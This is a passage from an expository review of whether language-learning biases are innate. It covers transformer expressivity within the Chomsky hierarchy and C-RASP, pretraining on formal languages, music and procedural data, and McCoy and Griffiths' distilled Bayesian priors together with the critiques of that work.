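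Studies of adult brains cannot show whether a specialization is innate, because specialization can also come from experience. Liu and Bedny (2025), in *Learning to Program "Recycles" Preexisting Frontoparietal Population Codes of Logical Algorithms*, scanned 22 undergraduates before and after their first Python course. The students read plain English descriptions of programs before the course and Python after it. Both times, activity in frontal and parietal regions distinguished loops from conditionals, and the patterns were similar. OneNeuro Initiative's *Researchers watched students' brains as they learned to program* (2025) quotes the researchers' conclusion that by college "your brain already has the neural foundations for programming". But students reach college after many years of schooling and speaking a language, so those foundations need not be innate.

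Llama 3.1 developed specialized neurons through training. Its designers did not assign any neurons to English, and its weights started out random, yet after training some neurons mattered much more for English than for code. A part of an adult brain that responds mainly to language could have become specialized in a similar way, or it could have been specialized from birth. Studies of adult programmers can't distinguish these possibilities, so researchers would need evidence from infants.

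## Artificial grammars and training on non-linguistic data

A formal language is a set of strings defined exactly by rules, and the strings need not mean anything. Researchers test which formal languages a network can learn, which reveals some of its biases. They also train networks on formal languages, music or other material without words before training them on English. If the earlier training helps them learn English, some of the biases that are useful for language can come from outside language.

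### The Chomsky hierarchy

In the 1950s, Chomsky sorted grammars into classes according to how much computation their languages require. Three sets of strings show what the main differences are:

| Set | In the set | Not in the set | What a machine must remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s | `1010` | `1011` | Whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd |
| Some a's, then equally many b's | `aaabbb` | `aabbb` | How many a's still need a b |
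| Nested brackets of several kinds | `([]){}` | `([)]` | Which brackets are open, and in what order |

The even-number set is regular, meaning that a machine with a fixed number of states can check it. Reading `1011`, the machine goes through the states odd, odd, even and odd, so it rejects the string. The other two sets are context-free. No fixed number of states is enough to check them, because the machine would have to keep track of the a's or open brackets, and a string can contain any number of these.

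A machine can check for equal runs of a's and b's with only a counter, but a counter is not enough for nested brackets of different kinds. In `([)]`, every bracket that opens also closes, but the round bracket closes while the square one inside it is still open. To catch this mistake, a machine needs a stack, a list from which it always removes the most recently added item first. The context-sensitive languages rank above the context-free ones and include sets of strings in which the second half must repeat the first, as in `123123`.

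Human languages fall mostly in the lower part of this hierarchy. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) explain in *Between Circuits and Chomsky* that regular grammars can describe most patterns of sounds and word endings, but not sentence structure, because clauses nest. Context-free grammars can describe nearly all sentence structure. One exception is a Swiss German construction with the word order "that we the children Hans the house let help paint", meaning "that we let the children help Hans paint the house". "The children" goes with "let", "Hans" with "help", and "the house" with "paint". These links cross, like the brackets in `([)]`, so an ordinary stack cannot match them.

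### What transformers can express

Attention computes a weighted average, which makes the even-number set awkward for a transformer. If one layer gives equal weight to every digit, changing a single digit changes the average by 0.1 in a 10-digit string and by 0.001 in a 1,000-digit string. But changing any digit changes the right answer, so the later layers have to detect a difference that shrinks as the string gets longer.

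Michael Hahn, a computational linguist, showed in 2020 that this limits any transformer with a fixed number of layers. As strings get longer, its answers about the even-number set get closer to guesses, and something similar happens with nested brackets of two kinds. Other researchers later got around the limit by setting the weights by hand, but training is unlikely to find such weights, for the reasons given in the earlier discussion of sensitive rules.

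Grégoire Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on short strings and tested them on longer ones to see what they learn in practice. Transformers failed even on some regular languages, including the set of strings with an even number of a given symbol. LSTMs did well on regular languages and on those that need only a counter. Only networks with an added memory, such as a stack, did well on harder languages.

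The Chomsky hierarchy is therefore a poor guide to which languages are hard for transformers. Theorists now describe transformers' abilities with two other systems, which Hu and colleagues use together. One is a logic called FO(M), which can count the positions in a string that meet some condition. FO(M) can define every language that a transformer can recognize, and possibly others. The other is a restricted programming language called C-RASP. A transformer can carry out any C-RASP program, and recent work suggests that the languages C-RASP can define are the ones that transformers learn well enough to handle strings longer than those they were trained on.

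C-RASP can check brackets of one kind by calculating the depth at each position i:

depth(i) = opening brackets up to i − closing brackets up to i

For `(())`, the depths are 1, 2, 1 and 0. A string is correct if the depth ends at 0 and never falls below it. With several kinds of bracket, C-RASP can keep a separate count for each kind, but in the incorrect string `([)]` each count also ends at 0 and never falls below it. To reject that string, a program has to match each closing bracket with its opening bracket. That requires comparing two positions at once, which FO(M) can do but C-RASP can't.

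C-RASP can define the set of strings in which brackets of different kinds may cross, but not the set in which they must nest properly. This reverses the sets' order in Chomsky's hierarchy, where the crossing set ranks higher because it is context-sensitive.

These limits apply to transformers that answer immediately, without writing out intermediate steps. Writing out the steps makes the task easier. For `1011`, a model can write "odd, odd, even, odd", where each new word depends only on the previous word and the next digit. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a slightly modified architecture can recognize every regular language if it can write a number of steps proportional to the length of its input. Current frontier models routinely write out their reasoning, so the limits on immediate answers don't apply to everything they can do.

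### Fluent English without counting

A transformer can write good English and still fail on the even-number set because English has no rule of that kind. The failure reflects the same bias toward less sensitive rules that Futrell and Mahowald think suits human languages. LSTMs count better than transformers, but transformers have overtaken them as language models. Neither kind of network learns every pattern equally well, and skill at simple counting is evidently not what matters most for learning English.

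English has nesting, but it is shallow. If strings contain two kinds of bracket and never have more than three open at once, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible lists of open brackets. A machine with 15 states, plus one for rejected strings, can therefore check every string, so nested brackets with a limit on depth form a regular language. A transformer that fails with 50 open brackets may still handle almost any sentence that people write.

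People also fail when nesting gets deep. Most listeners cannot follow the earlier sentence about the mouse, the cat and the dog, although they have to match only three subjects with their verbs. *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?* treats artificial networks as a possible guide to this limit. In networks trained to predict words, a few specialized units can come to handle most of the links between distant words, so the networks may be unable to handle a second link nested inside the first.

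Katzir's distinction between what people know and how well they perform in the moment can explain why people fail on deep nesting. It could also explain the failures of transformers, which do better when they write out intermediate steps. Failure on deep nesting therefore doesn't separate the models from people, and a model that handled 50 levels would be less like a human listener.

### Music and brackets before language

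In 2020, Isabel Papadimitriou and Dan Jurafsky trained LSTMs on either music or computer code, then froze all the weights except the word representations and trained those on Spanish. Both groups of networks predicted Spanish better than networks first trained on random data.

The 2020 experiments used two artificial languages made of matching pairs to investigate why training on music helped networks learn language. The pairs nested like brackets in one language but did not have to nest in the other, and training on either language helped about equally. *Listen and Chant Before You Read* (Nomura, 2026) presents the experiments as an argument that networks acquire hierarchical structure from music and reuse it for language. This comparison does not support that reading. The networks may have benefited from practice at linking distant symbols.

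Hu and colleagues tested which properties of a formal language matter for transformers. Their networks trained briefly on one of four languages and then on English web text:

| Language | Example | Class | Can C-RASP define it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets of one kind | `((()))` | Context-free | Yes |
| Nested brackets of many kinds | `([{}])` | Context-free | No |
| Brackets that may cross | `([{])}` | Context-sensitive | Yes |
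| Exact copies | `123123` | Context-sensitive | No |

They predicted that the best language to train on would have dependencies like those of human language and be definable in C-RASP. Brackets that may cross did best, followed by nested brackets of many kinds. Training on exact copies did not help, however long it lasted. Training on brackets beyond an optimal amount made the network worse at English.

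The largest network, with a billion weights, reached its final prediction error after 1.63 billion tokens when trained only on English. A network that began with about 30 million tokens of brackets reached the same error after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer. Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of English. In a smaller network, training first on any of the four formal languages also raised scores on BLiMP's minimal pairs, while the same amount of extra English did not.

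This result is striking, but the text that remained was still more than ten times what a child hears by age five. Scores in some BLiMP categories also fell. When Yang and colleagues gave their 10-million-word models an early round of training on brackets, scores on PoSH-Bench did not improve consistently.

### Lower loss, but no better grammar

In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-sized networks on a wider range of material: piano music, protein sequences, strings from an artificial grammar based on English sentences, or cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own current state and those of its two neighbors. The networks then trained on a mixture of English, Dutch and Chinese from the BabyLM project.

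Music, the artificial grammar and the simpler of two sets of automata most clearly improved next-word prediction. A network trained on the best of these as well as on language needed only about 60% as many tokens, including the non-linguistic ones, to match a network trained on language alone. But the gains did not carry over to tests of grammar, reading comprehension and knowledge. When networks had no further training on the tests, the simpler automata raised their scores by about 0.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. On tests of syntax, where practice with hierarchy might be expected to help most, no improvement exceeded two points.

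Training first on English Wikipedia was much more effective than training first on any of the non-linguistic material. It lowered the prediction error most and raised the test scores by 1.2 points. Hu and colleagues found that brackets helped more than extra English, but they made a different comparison. They added only 500 training steps of English to 10,000 steps of the same kind of text, so the network had little new to learn. Veitsman and colleagues trained on Wikipedia until the network stopped improving, and English made up only a third of the text that followed.

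The disagreement about grammar tests is harder to explain. The two teams used different networks, languages and tests, and Veitsman and colleagues describe the earlier BLiMP gains as limited. It is too early to say that networks learn grammar from brackets, but there is much better evidence that training on brackets speeds up next-word prediction.

Even material that doesn't resemble sentences can do that. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, used data generated by simple procedures such as sorting a list or removing repeated items, which turns `122` into `12`. These data made up only 0.1% to 0.3% of the training tokens, but networks trained with them matched the usual performance using 55% of the ordinary English text, 67% of a collection of code and 86% of a collection of mathematics problems. Nomura reports that Lee and colleagues (2026) lowered perplexity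 by up to 6% with a more elaborate kind of cellular automaton.

### Useful structure or better starting weights

Such gains do not prove that a network has learned anything it can reuse. Simply making a network's random starting weights larger or smaller can speed up learning. Early training on any material might help just by moving the weights to a better size. Researchers have tested this with controls that keep some features of the early training and destroy others:

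| Control | What it keeps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers instead of structured data | Extra training | Worse than no early training for Hu and colleagues, slightly better for Veitsman and colleagues |
| Strings that imitate the short sequences in bracket data | Frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples | Worse than real brackets for Hu and colleagues |
| Sequences with their symbols shuffled | The symbols in each sequence | No gain on Jiang and colleagues' tests of simple skills |
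| Trained weights shuffled within each layer | The sizes of the weights | Large loss of accuracy on the same tests |

The tests of simple skills in the last two rows included finding an item in a list, arithmetic and sorting. Training on nested brackets raised accuracy at finding an item in a list from 10% to 98%, which a better size of weights cannot explain. In language modeling, however, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, found that part of the improvement remained after they shuffled the weights, so that part came from the better size of the weights, not their order.

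Hu and colleagues tested more directly whether a network reuses for English what it learned from brackets. They trained a network on brackets that may cross and identified the half of its attention components that mattered most for brackets. They then trained the whole network on English and switched off the other half. The network predicted English better with this half than with a random half or the half that mattered less for brackets. It did worse than the complete network, so predicting English also depended on components that mattered less for brackets.

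Together, the controls show that networks reuse some of what they learn from non-linguistic data, but not that what they reuse is grammar. Sorting numbers and removing repeated items require a network to look back and compare symbols, which is useful for predicting almost any sequence. Veitsman and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because a network could get better at such general operations without getting better at distinguishing grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

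### Installing a preference for simple grammars

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) tried to give a neural network a Bayesian model's strong preference for simple rules. This preference lets Bayesian models learn an artificial language from a handful of examples, but they are too slow to learn from ordinary English. Neural networks can learn from ordinary English but need many examples.

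They wrote a program that generates formal languages from a few building blocks. One block repeats a pattern or nests it inside itself, and another makes two parts of a string match. Languages that need few blocks come up more often. The network was an LSTM, because the method worked less well with transformers. Its training used meta-learning, in which a network practices learning many tasks so that it can learn new ones faster:

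1. Generate a language, and produce some strings from it.
2. Copy the network, and train the copy on between 10 and 200 of the strings.
3. Test the copy on 1,000 strings from the same language.
4. Adjust the original network's weights so that a new copy would learn this language better.

McCoy and Griffiths repeated this for 25,000 languages. The result is a set of starting weights from which a network can quickly learn a similar language, rather than a network that knows all 25,000.

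They then tested the network on 56 new formal languages that Yang and Piantadosi had used for a Bayesian model in 2022. An ordinary LSTM needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian model to reach the same score. The specially prepared network came close to the Bayesian model's performance and took at most five minutes per language, while the Bayesian model took up to seven days.

The results on English were much weaker. McCoy and Griffiths trained both networks on 8.6 million words that parents spoke to their children. The prepared network reached a perplexity of 19.66 and the ordinary one 19.75, a difference of less than half a percent. Both did far better than a 5-gram model, which reached 24.4. On four collections of minimal pairs, the prepared network's advantage was only about 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points.

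The benefit was clearest on sentences with repeated phrases, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". The prepared network usually performed better as the number of phrases grew, which makes sense because repetition was one of the building blocks. Without such sentences, its advantage disappeared on one of the four collections.

### Bowers's criticism and two others

Jeffrey Bowers argues in a reply, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?* (2025), that the simulations do not show rapid learning of English. Bowers agrees that the finding would be important if correct, because it would suggest that language models can serve as models of children once they have something like universal grammar.

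Bowers is right about English. McCoy and Griffiths suggest that 8.6 million words may already contain enough evidence that a bias adds little, and they found larger improvements for some combinations of network size and smaller amounts of text. But 8.6 million words is slightly less than children usually hear by age five. If an innate bias makes it possible to learn from a child's input, it should make a large difference with about this much text. Instead, the ordinary network did almost as well as the one with the bias.

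A different bias might still help. The network learned to expect simple formal languages, and few rules of English syntax depend directly on the building blocks that McCoy and Griffiths chose. This somewhat supports the nativist reply that these were the wrong biases.

It is also unclear which bias the procedure installed. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, repeated it with 5,000 formal languages and varied how often simple and complex ones appeared. If the network were learning a preference for simplicity, training on mostly simple languages should have worked better, but it made no clear difference.

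In another experiment, they used a single language for all the practice but changed which symbols stood for what. Practice on equal runs of a's, b's and c's could help as much as practice on all 5,000 languages, while practice on a regular language helped little. They propose that the network acquires a mechanism, probably a counter, that it can reuse for other languages. A related kind of network that cannot build such counters gained nothing from the practice, which supports this proposal. But they did not look for counters inside the networks or test the networks on human language.

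McCoy and Griffiths have some evidence that their choice of languages mattered. When they removed the building block for repetition and nesting, the network became worse at formal languages that needed it. This result also fits Goodale and colleagues' explanation, since training doesn't favor a mechanism that the network never needs.

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) objects that a Bayesian preference should keep influencing the learner as evidence comes in. McCoy and Griffiths's method only gives the network a good starting point, and nothing holds it there afterward. They stopped training on each formal language after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues trained the network for longer, it fitted its examples better but became worse at predicting new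 strings.

They also tested it on strings with equal runs of a's and b's. After training on 1,000 examples, the longest of which had 16 a's, the network scored perfectly on McCoy and Griffiths's measure. But it correctly predicted the end of the string only for strings with up to 38 a's. The measure didn't detect this limit because it uses only the 25 most common strings in a language, and shorter strings are more common in this one, so it never tests more than 25 a's. With other amounts of training, the limit was between 39 and 51.

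This failure is weak evidence that the network differs from people, since few listeners could match 39 a's to 39 b's without deliberately counting. But it does show that the network had not learned the general rule that the Bayesian model learned from the same number of examples.

### Where an installed bias comes from

McCoy and Griffiths use meta-learning only as a tool for giving a network a chosen bias. They do not propose that children acquire their biases by practicing on thousands of languages. The network began its English training with weights already shaped by 25,000 other languages, whose building blocks McCoy and Griffiths had modeled on patterns in human language. So even if the network had learned English from very little text, that would not have shown that a learner can do so without a prior bias toward language-like patterns.

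A child would have to get an equivalent bias from somewhere. It could have evolved, which would make it innate, but researchers would still have to find out whether it served only language. Infants could also learn it by watching, listening and moving before they understand any words, in which case it would not be innate.

The experiments with music and cellular automata make the second possibility more credible, because they show that experience without language can help a network learn to predict language faster. But infants don't learn from sorted lists or cellular automata, and none of these networks learned grammar from a child's input as well as a child does. A closer test would train a network on something like the sights and sounds of an infant's first year, with the speech removed, and then on about as much text as a child hears speech. If this network learned the rare constructions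 in the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument and a network trained only on the text did not, the missing bias could have come from general experience.
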